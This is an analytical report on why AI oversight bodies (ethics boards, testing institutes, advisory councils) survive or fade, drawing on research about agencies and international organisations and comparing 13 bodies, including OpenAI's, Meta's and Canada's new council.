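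They tested this on 395 of the agencies in Lewis's data, 227 of which had closed. In their models, the risk of closure peaked somewhere between the second and the twelfth year, depending on the method. The later decline is well supported, but the evidence for the early rise is weaker. In the model that assumed least about the shape of the curve, the difference between the first and fifth years was only just significant at the 10% level.

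The same study found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government was short of money. In its main estimate, a federal deficit $100 billion larger was associated with a yearly risk of closure about a third lower. Closing an agency involves severance pay, relocation and political favours to its supporters, even though politicians usually say they are doing it to save money. Closing a panel of unpaid advisers requires little of this, so deficits probably do little to protect one.

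Most AI oversight bodies date from 2018 or later, and the testing institutes from 2023 or later. Many are therefore at or near the ages when American agencies were most likely to close, so surviving three years does not show that a body will last.

The effects of a body's design may also change as it ages. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied the 63 federal bodies created in Roosevelt's first term, 16 of which still existed in 2007. Bodies led by a board or commission had a higher risk of ending than others for about six and a half years, and a lower risk after that. Bodies outside any larger department followed a similar pattern, but the change came after about five and a half years. Creation by law had no clear effect once the researchers controlled for other differences, though a study of 63 bodies could easily miss a moderate effect.

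These results count against recommending an independent board as the safest design for a new body. But Roosevelt's government created many of these bodies quickly to deal with the Depression, and some closed because the emergency had passed. Of those that closed, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress, so the party that created them usually ended them. The work of AI oversight bodies has no comparable end in sight.

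### International bodies that meet without achieving much

Counting closures misses bodies that still exist but do very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) tried to count these among 70 international organisations that promoted free trade between 1948 and 2013. She classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded as much with one another as their size, distance and shared history would predict. She called it a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than that. She counted it as dead if a standard yearbook listed it as inactive or left it out.

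By this measure, about 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. Trade is a rough test of an organisation's work, because its officials can press governments to remove barriers but cannot make companies trade. Even so, checking only whether each organisation still had an office would not have distinguished the living ones from the zombies.

Organisations were more likely to be alive if they had more freedom to act or were based in cities where skilled people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its own staff for living there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50% in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Poverty and violence raise that figure and can also disrupt an organisation directly, so it is an imperfect measure of staff quality. An AI institute's main obstacle to hiring is more likely to be the salaries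 that AI companies pay than its location. The finding probably still applies, because an institute that cannot hire good engineers may keep meeting and publishing without doing much testing.

Gray's later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), replaced the three categories with four: life, stagnation, change and decline. She recommends comparing a body's meetings and output with its own past record, which suits AI bodies better than a trade forecast does. She also warns that a quiet body has not necessarily failed. The organisation that coordinated American aid to Europe after the Second World War lost its main purpose in the 1950s but kept meeting, and in 1961 its members turned it into the OECD. A dormant AI committee with a legal mandate, such as NAIAC, might likewise be easier to revive than to recreate.

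Gray's brief distinguishes a lack of capacity from a lack of political demand. More staff can help when governments want to use a body that cannot keep up with its work, but not when the governments in charge do not want it to act.

In *Death of international organizations* (2018), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied a much wider range of organisations and found that 218 of the 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. This is much higher than Gray's 10%, partly because the two seem to count different things. Gray's figure appears to be the share of all yearly observations in which an organisation was dead, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's is the share of organisations that had died by 2015.

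Organisations with worldwide membership or several broad purposes survived better than regional or narrow ones, probably because they could adapt their work when circumstances changed. Technical and scientific organisations also tended to survive, whereas security organisations ceased to exist more often than average. An AI body that works on national security could count as either a technical or a security organisation. The study doesn't cover the UN's scientific panel on AI because it excluded bodies created by other international organisations. Earlier research found that bodies created this way disappeared at a significantly higher rate in the 1980s and early 1990s.

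### Does independence on paper predict independence in practice?

An oversight body's survival is not much use if the body does whatever its creator wants. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compares regulators' legal independence with their independence in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) explains how researchers measure each. The score for legal independence covers factors such as the length of the head's term, who can dismiss the head, where the budget comes from and who can overturn decisions. The score for practical independence covers how often people move between the regulator and politics, how often regulators and politicians are in contact, whether appointments follow party lines, and how much politicians influence the budget.

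Maggetti concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for practical independence. Across 16 European regulators of finance, telecoms and competition, legal independence accounted for only 5% of the variation in practical independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than expected from its legal position, and Sweden's was less independent than expected.

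That 5% supports only limited conclusions. The estimated effect was 0.37, on a scale where 1 would mean that practical independence rises in step with legal independence, but the standard error was 0.43. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to a very strong one. All 16 regulators also had at least moderate legal independence, so the sample cannot show what happens to bodies with almost none, such as many AI institutes and company boards.

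Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found more encouragingly that legal independence was an important predictor of actual independence among Western European regulators. They used chief executive appointments to gauge how far politicians controlled an agency. The rule of law and the number of parties and institutions whose consent a government needs to change policy also mattered. Appointments are only a partial measure, because party ties don't reliably show whether a chief executive will defy a minister.

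The two studies suggest that legal protections probably help but guarantee little. Neither result is a good reason to leave legal protections out when creating a new AI body. The studies provide less evidence on whether a regulator can resist the companies it oversees when those companies hold most of the relevant expertise, as AI developers do.

### Announcing a policy and not carrying it out

Governments create independent regulators partly because they need them and partly because such regulators are already common elsewhere. Gilardi and Maggetti report that a country was more likely to create one in a given industry when more already existed in other countries and industries. Governments at first had to explain why they wanted an independent regulator, but later, at least for industries such as energy and telecoms, they had to justify not wanting one.

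In a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt a department or procedure because outsiders regard it as the mark of a responsible organisation, whether or not it helps with the work. If the procedure would interfere with the work, managers keep it separate from daily decisions and avoid inspecting it closely. Researchers call this separation decoupling. A company might set up a safety committee that meets every month but never hears about a product before its launch.

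In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac reported that some large American companies had announced share buybacks, in which a company spends cash on its own shares, and then not carried them out. Investors tend to like buybacks, partly because they leave managers less money to waste. Companies were more likely not to follow through where chief executives had more power over their boards. A company can have an innocent reason for not buying, such as a sudden rise in its share price, but that would not explain the link with powerful chief executives.

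Buybacks are relatively easy to check because companies publish how many shares they have bought. An ethics board's influence on a product is much harder to check, so it is probably easier for an AI company to announce a board and not follow through.

"Ethics washing" is the AI version of this argument. Schuett and colleagues use the term for ethics principles that serve mainly as public relations, and critics apply it to boards and councils too. In a 2018 essay, the researcher Ben Wagner added that companies may offer ethics as an alternative to regulation. On this view, an ineffective board can do harm because lawmakers may conclude from it that they don't need to act.

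In a 2020 paper, *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued that people who dismiss all ethical work in technology companies as a cover discard a useful way of judging what those companies do. Even insincere promises can have real effects. Schuett and colleagues note that employees can threaten to leave when a company violates its principles, and that outsiders can hold it to principles it has published. Google's old motto, "don't be evil", reportedly had a significant influence on its culture.

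Ethics washing is also hard to prove because it is a claim about motives. A board may achieve nothing because its creators never meant it to, or because they wanted it to work but gave it too few staff. Decoupling is the better concept for most purposes, since it requires only comparing what a company announced with what it did.

### Bodies that are weak by design

A body may also be weak because its opponents helped to design it, as the political scientist Terry Moe argued about American agencies in 1989. Passing a law usually requires compromise, so people who oppose a new agency get a say in its structure and use that influence to make the agency slow, divided or easy to challenge. Its supporters also weaken it by restricting it with detailed rules, because they fear that their opponents will control it one day.

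Moe used workplace safety as an example. The 1970 law that created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration assigned the related research to a different department and employers' appeals to a separate commission. Each arrangement has a reasonable justification, but together they left the new agency with less control over its own work.

Moe's argument makes design features hard to read as causes. A coalition strong enough to pass a statute may also be strong enough to defend the body later. Lewis's finding that statutory agencies ran half the risk could then partly reflect the strength of their supporters. Suppose that 20% of strongly supported bodies close and 60% of weakly supported ones do, and that a statute makes no difference to either group. If supporters of the strong bodies win statutes much more often, the figures might look like this (the numbers are invented):

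| | With a statute | Without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 80 bodies, of which 16 close | 20 bodies, of which 4 close |
| Weak support | 20 bodies, of which 12 close | 80 bodies, of which 48 close |
| All bodies | 100 bodies, of which 28 close | 100 bodies, of which 52 close |

In this example, bodies with a statute close about half as often as bodies without one, even though the statute does nothing to keep them open. Researchers can correct for this only if they can measure support, and party control is a crude measure of it.

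A simple comparison of closure rates can also err in the other direction, making protections look weaker than they are. Politicians have most reason to protect a body when they expect their successors to attack it, so the best-protected bodies may also have the most determined opponents. Closure rates alone are not enough to determine which error is larger.

Gray (2018) doubts that Moe's argument applies to international organisations. Governments do not have to create them, and she thinks they would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for something they expected to fail. Her example is CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organisation that later struggled to recruit staff to Georgetown, Guyana. Guyana was relatively prosperous when the members chose it, so they did not deliberately choose an unattractive location.

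Her reply is less convincing for AI bodies, because announcing one can relieve public pressure by itself, and a minister or chief executive can do that without renting a building or hiring anybody. But Moe's argument holds even if nobody wants the body to fail. A company's safety staff may want a powerful board while its product managers want none, and an advisory board that meets four times a year is a natural compromise.

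### Research on AI boards themselves

Schuett and colleagues set out five choices that a company makes when it designs an AI ethics board:

- what the board is responsible for;
- what legal structure it has;
- who sits on it;
- how it makes decisions, and whether they are binding;
- what resources it gets.

A board could advise the company's directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess particular risks, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. It could do several of these at once, but each has a drawback. If a board helps with risk assessments, for example, other teams may check less carefully because they assume the board will catch their mistakes. Reviewing overall risk management takes time and specialist knowledge that part-time members may not have. A board that handles whistleblowers badly could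 leave them worse off than if they had never come forward.

The paper describes design options for boards but does not measure how boards with different designs performed. In 2023, it called the subject understudied; existing research then included case studies of Meta's Oversight Board and an internal committee at Microsoft. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare outcomes across a large sample of AI boards or institutes.

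The research on agencies fills only part of that gap. It covers government agencies, but a company's board has no legislature to defend it. It also includes only agencies that opened, so it cannot explain why a government would announce one and then appoint nobody. A study of AI bodies would have to start from the announcements and record each body's planned powers before anyone knew what would happen to it.

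The EU's national AI authorities may be the best bodies to study first. The AI Act required every member state to have them, regardless of how much it supported AI oversight. Each government still chose its authority's form and budget, so a reluctant one could choose a weak design. Researchers would therefore need to record how much support each authority had at the start as well as what happened to it later.

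## Which design features separate the bodies that acted from those that did not

Until somebody carries out such a study, the best available evidence is a comparison of individual cases. The table covers 13 of the best-documented bodies. They are not a random sample, so they can suggest which features matter but not how much. A question mark shows a doubtful entry, and the columns follow these rules:

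- Legal basis: the strongest document behind the body, which may be a law, a charter or contract, or just a decision that its creator announced.
- Who can end it: the people whose agreement is legally enough to abolish it. Leaving it without members or money does not count.
- Money: who pays. "Locked" means that the payer cannot take back what it has paid in.
- Information: a "right" is legally enforceable, while a "promise" is any other commitment or voluntary agreement.
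- Decisions: what the body can order. If it can order nothing, the entry is "advice".
- Publishing: "yes" means that the body can publish its findings without permission, or that a law requires publication.
- Appointment deadline: a date that a binding document sets for choosing members.
- Furthest step: the furthest of the six steps that public evidence supports, at the body's best moment, even if an earlier step is in doubt.

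| Body | Legal basis | Who can end it | Money | Information | Decisions | Publishing | Appointment deadline | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's AI Advisory Body | Decision | Minister | Government | None | Advice | ? | None | Announced |
| Google's 2019 council | Decision | Google | Google? | None | Advice | No | None | Constituted? |
| DeepMind's health panel | Decision | DeepMind or Google | DeepMind? | Promise? | Advice | Yes | None | Informed |
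| New York City's task force | Law | City Council (the law also set an end date) | City? | None | Advice | Yes | 120 days | Constituted |
| NAIAC | Law | Congress | Government | None | Advice | Yes | None | Resourced |
| US institute | Decision | Commerce secretary | Government | Promise | Advice | No | None | Heeded |
| UK institute | Decision | Ministers | Government | Promise | Advice | Partly? | None | Tested? |
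| Axon's ethics board | Decision | Axon | Axon | Promise | Advice | Partly | None | Heeded |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Charter | Its own members | OpenAI | Right | Dismiss the chief executive | Yes? | None | Heeded, for five days |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Contract | Nonprofit's board, with California's consent? | OpenAI | Right | Halt a release | No? | None? | Heeded |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Charter and trust | Meta, trustees and board together? | Meta, locked | Promise | Keep or remove a post | Yes | None | Tested? |
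| Anthropic's trust | Charter and trust | Several parties together? | Anthropic? | Promise? | Choose most directors | Partly? | None | Resourced? |
| EU AI Office | Law | EU legislators | EU budget | Right | Fine developers, restrict models | Partly? | None | Informed? |

Two entries are marked "Tested?" because the UK institute survived a change of government but had no legal powers to lose, and Meta's board kept its powers after overruling management but later lost funding.

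Six of the 13 bodies got as far as "heeded", but none of the three with a basis in law did. The table is evidence against treating a statute as the main thing to ask for. It doesn't show that laws do harm, since the EU office had held its enforcement powers for only four months and the other two laws gave their committees no access to anything.

### Laws and appointment deadlines

The best evidence that a statute protects a committee comes from two American AI committees that the Trump administration inherited in January 2025. The Department of Homeland Security closed its AI board without needing anyone's consent, while the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created, still exists in law. The two were similar enough to suggest that a statute can prevent formal abolition, although it is unclear whether anyone wanted to abolish NAIAC. They don't show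 that a statute keeps a committee working, because there is no sign that NAIAC has met since early 2025.

New York City's task force is the best counterexample, and the City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018) helps explain why. The law gave the mayor 120 days to set up the task force, and he announced its outside members 119 days after the law took effect. (Richardson gives a slightly earlier deadline, which would make the mayor five days late.) But the law explicitly did not require officials to follow the task force's recommendations. It also did not require them to disclose proprietary information or information that might interfere with policing or public safety.

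The council had considered a much stronger law. According to Richardson, the original bill would have required agencies to publish the source code of their algorithms, and a later draft would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated system in use. Negotiators removed both requirements, and the council passed what remained 47–0. The task force then spent much of its existence asking for such a list.

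The appointment deadline, which stayed in the law, appears to have worked. OpenAI also met its deadline for finding a second nonprofit director from outside the company's board, but most EU governments missed their deadline for naming AI authorities. A deadline probably works better when one identifiable person is responsible for meeting it and no law has to be passed first.

### Access to information

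New York also provides the best evidence that oversight bodies need information rights. In April 2019 the task force's chair, a city official, told the council that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems, even for the task force. In its final report, the task force acknowledged that it had "faced challenges" over "proprietary and other sensitive types of City information", according to Nextgov. That phrase is close to the wording of the law's exemptions. Seattle was already updating a list of its surveillance technologies every quarter, which shows that such a list was possible.

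OpenAI's 2023 directors had a strong legal claim to information, yet Helen Toner said they learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A right to ask is of little use to part-time directors who don't know what to ask about and have no staff to find out. The American and British institutes had no legal right to see models, but companies gave them access voluntarily, and their engineers found flaws that the companies fixed.

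An enforceable right to information matters most once cooperation breaks down. The Oversight Board's (2023) charter commits Meta to provide the information "reasonably required" for a case, but it names nobody who can settle disputes over what is reasonable. In the Trump case, Facebook left several of the board's questions unanswered.

### The power to decide

The two OpenAI bodies are useful to compare because they oversaw the same company under the same chief executive. The 2023 board dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out. The safety committee has a narrower "effective approval right" over safety and security matters, according to the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). It has formally requested two delays, and its chair says the company did not resist. This suggests that power over one product is easier to use than power over the chief executive, but it does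 not show that the committee would win an expensive dispute.

Binding power is not always necessary either. Axon gave up face recognition in 2019 on the advice of a board whose recommendations were not binding. At Meta, the Oversight Board's advice may have affected more people than its binding decisions. Turner, writing for Meta, reports that the company followed the board's guidance and made its notices to users more specific when it removed posts that governments had reported as illegal. Over a year, the rate at which it notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These are Meta's own figures, but such a change affects far more people than restoring one post.

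Meta also has to respond to the board's recommendations within 60 days, according to MediaPost. Companies and ministers should be more willing to accept a duty to reply than a duty to obey, because it concedes much less. It also creates the dated record outsiders need to judge whether anyone listened. But a company can reply on time and still reject the recommendations. Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because commercial interests can easily override ethics.

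### Independent money

Of the 13 bodies, Meta's Oversight Board has the best-protected funding. Meta has locked it in a trust, and the charter says that members' pay cannot depend on how they rule. Even so, Meta's cuts left staff expecting another round of layoffs in 2026, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Meta had also been sending the board fewer cases and policy questions.

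The trust has given the board more time to operate, though Meta has promised money only through 2028. One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new organisation to do similar work for other platforms, which would hardly be possible if Meta could withdraw the trust's money at any time.

Overseers can act independently even when the company they oversee pays them. Axon paid the members of its oversight board directly, and most of them still voted against its drone trial. They had other jobs, so they could afford to lose the fee. Salaried staff depend more on their pay, so protected funding matters more for an institute than for a panel.

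For bodies that test AI models, the amount of money may matter more than its source. Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, defended keeping his country's AI Safety Institute inside his department by telling senators that Britain and Canada had done the same, AAP reported. Britain's record shows that an institute inside a department can do serious testing, but AAP put its budget at A$120 million a year, while Australia's institute had A$3.5 million for its first financial year. The British institute is also about two years older and hired its engineers before many other governments were competing for them, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of money.

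### Freedom to publish

In November 2025 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, declined to tell an interviewer whether it had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential, according to Fortune. Six months later he disclosed the two requests in court. The committee had influenced OpenAI without publishing anything, which shows that a body can have an effect without being able to speak in public.

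The public learned about the delays only because Musk sued. If a future chair never asks for a delay, outsiders will not be able to tell. The US institute has the same problem, since a single instruction ended its ability to report on American models. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test vehicles and publish the results.

Axon provides the best case for letting an oversight body publish. The company paused its drone only after nine members of its ethics board had publicly resigned. In the Policing Project's statement, the members also argued that telling the public what Axon was considering had helped lawmakers and activists. But a body also needs information to publish. New York's law required the mayor to post the task force's report within 10 days of receiving it, but the members had little to reveal because they had never seen a list of systems.

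### Outsiders with something to lose

An oversight body is probably safer if outsiders would challenge its creator for closing or ignoring it. Axon had to worry about its public customers, and OpenAI has to worry about the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI must send California the contract that gives the committee its approval right, along with any material amendments, so at least one outsider with power to sue should notice if the company weakens that right.

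In 2023 OpenAI's investors and staff mostly opposed the board, and no comparable group stood to lose if the board gave in. Similarly, the loudest protesters over Google's 2019 council wanted to change its membership, and almost nobody campaigned to keep it open.

New York is again the best counterexample. Advocates and researchers wrote repeatedly to the mayor and the task force, and the city comptroller asked for details of eight types of automated system. The task force then announced two public forums, but the city still did not produce the list. In Australia, the opposition's protest came too late because the government had dropped the advisory body months before the public found out.

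Outsiders therefore seem to help only if they find out in time and control something the creator needs, such as sales, staff or legal approval. This condition explains the known conflicts better than any other feature, but partly because the outsiders who mattered are easy to identify afterwards. Before November 2023, for example, an observer might reasonably have expected OpenAI's employees to defend its charter.

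### Would politics and money have decided anyway?

A sceptic could argue that design hardly matters. Australia's body ended after a change of minister, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its advisers on the day a new president took office. At OpenAI, Altman's dismissal threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. Even decisions that look like successful oversight may have other causes. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI researchers' concerns. But the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, when a show of caution would have been useful.

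The American and British institutes are the best pair for testing this explanation. Both date from November 2023, are part of a government department, have no statutory basis and rely on voluntary agreements with largely the same companies. Three years later, the British institute was well funded and still publishing, while the American one had little money and no permanent director, and had published very little about American models.

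The British and American institutes had almost the same legal form, so it cannot explain this difference. Political support explains it much better, and the comparison shows how completely a body without legal protection depends on that support. But the comparison can't show that a statute would have saved the American institute, or separate the effect of political support from that of money, since ministers who value an institute tend to fund it. The British institute was also in an easier position because its testers mostly criticise foreign companies.

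The sceptic's explanation is weaker for bodies that faced the same pressure but had different designs. The same change of president ended the Homeland Security board, while NAIAC continued to exist in law and the testing institute kept working for more than a year. In Lewis's study of American agencies, party control and having a statute both mattered. Whether anyone tries to weaken a body probably depends mostly on politics and money, but its design affects how long weakening it takes, whose consent is required, and whether the public finds out. Design therefore matters less than announcements of new bodies usually suggest, though a delay of a year or two can be longer than a minister's remaining time in office.

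### Closing a body can be the right decision

New York's law required the task force to dissolve 60 days after delivering its report. Its failure to get a list of the city's automated systems led to a useful proposal. A week after the report came out, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill that would require every city department to list its automated systems each year, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. Requiring agencies to report annually is a better way to maintain an inventory than relying on a temporary group of experts, so keeping the task force open would have been the wrong remedy.

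Ayres defended the Australian decision, telling senators that he had no worries about his department giving him "frank and fearless advice" and that the institute would become stronger over time. A government that can afford only one body might reasonably choose the one that can test AI systems.

Readers can use the table's columns to check claims that a new body replaces an old one. Australia's institute has better access to information than the advisory body would have had, but it is less independent of the minister, and neither could issue orders. Axon's second council was more clearly worse than its first, because it had a narrower remit and an Axon executive was in charge.

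### Scoring Canada's new council

On 2 October 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence. The announcement, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), names 13 members, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who studies how to govern it. Oversight is only part of the council's job, because it will advise on speeding up AI adoption and building up Canadian companies as well as on making AI safer.

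Each feature scores one point if it is clearly present, half a point if it is partly present, and zero if there is no sign of it.

| Feature | What the government has announced | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | The prime minister created the council by announcement | 0 |
| Independent money | A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, will support it | 0 |
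| Information rights | None | 0 |
| Binding decisions | Ministers and departments remain responsible for all decisions | 0 |
| Freedom to publish | It promises "independent" advice but does not say who may publish it | 0 or 1 |
| Outsiders with something to lose | Well-known members could attract attention by resigning, but nobody outside has a legal or financial hold on the government | ½ |

The council therefore scores between half a point and one and a half points out of six. It does better on the steps, because Carney named the members on the day he announced it. Australia never named members for its body in 15 months. Rating the council "constituted" is reasonable if the announcement counts as a written mandate, but doubtful if the council still needs separate terms of reference.

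The council's low score shows how much it depends on one person and does not predict that it will fail. The British institute would not score much better, and it does a great deal of work. Carney will "play an active role" in setting the council's agenda, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026). His involvement makes him more likely to listen to the council, but it also makes the council less likely to examine something he would rather avoid. A successor with other priorities could let it lapse without telling Parliament.

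Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he also announced in the autumn of 2026, shows that a score of this kind is a poor guide to how quickly a body acts. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that four officials lead it and that it has no statutory authority. It would score close to zero, yet it appears to be the task force that set the December deadline for six companies to hire outside auditors. The president's backing gives it influence that Canada's council lacks, but he could withdraw that backing at any time.

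Carney could raise the score of Canada's council without giving up any power to decide. He could let the members publish their advice without permission and promise a written reply within 60 days, as Meta does for its board. Canadians could then compare the advice with what the government did.
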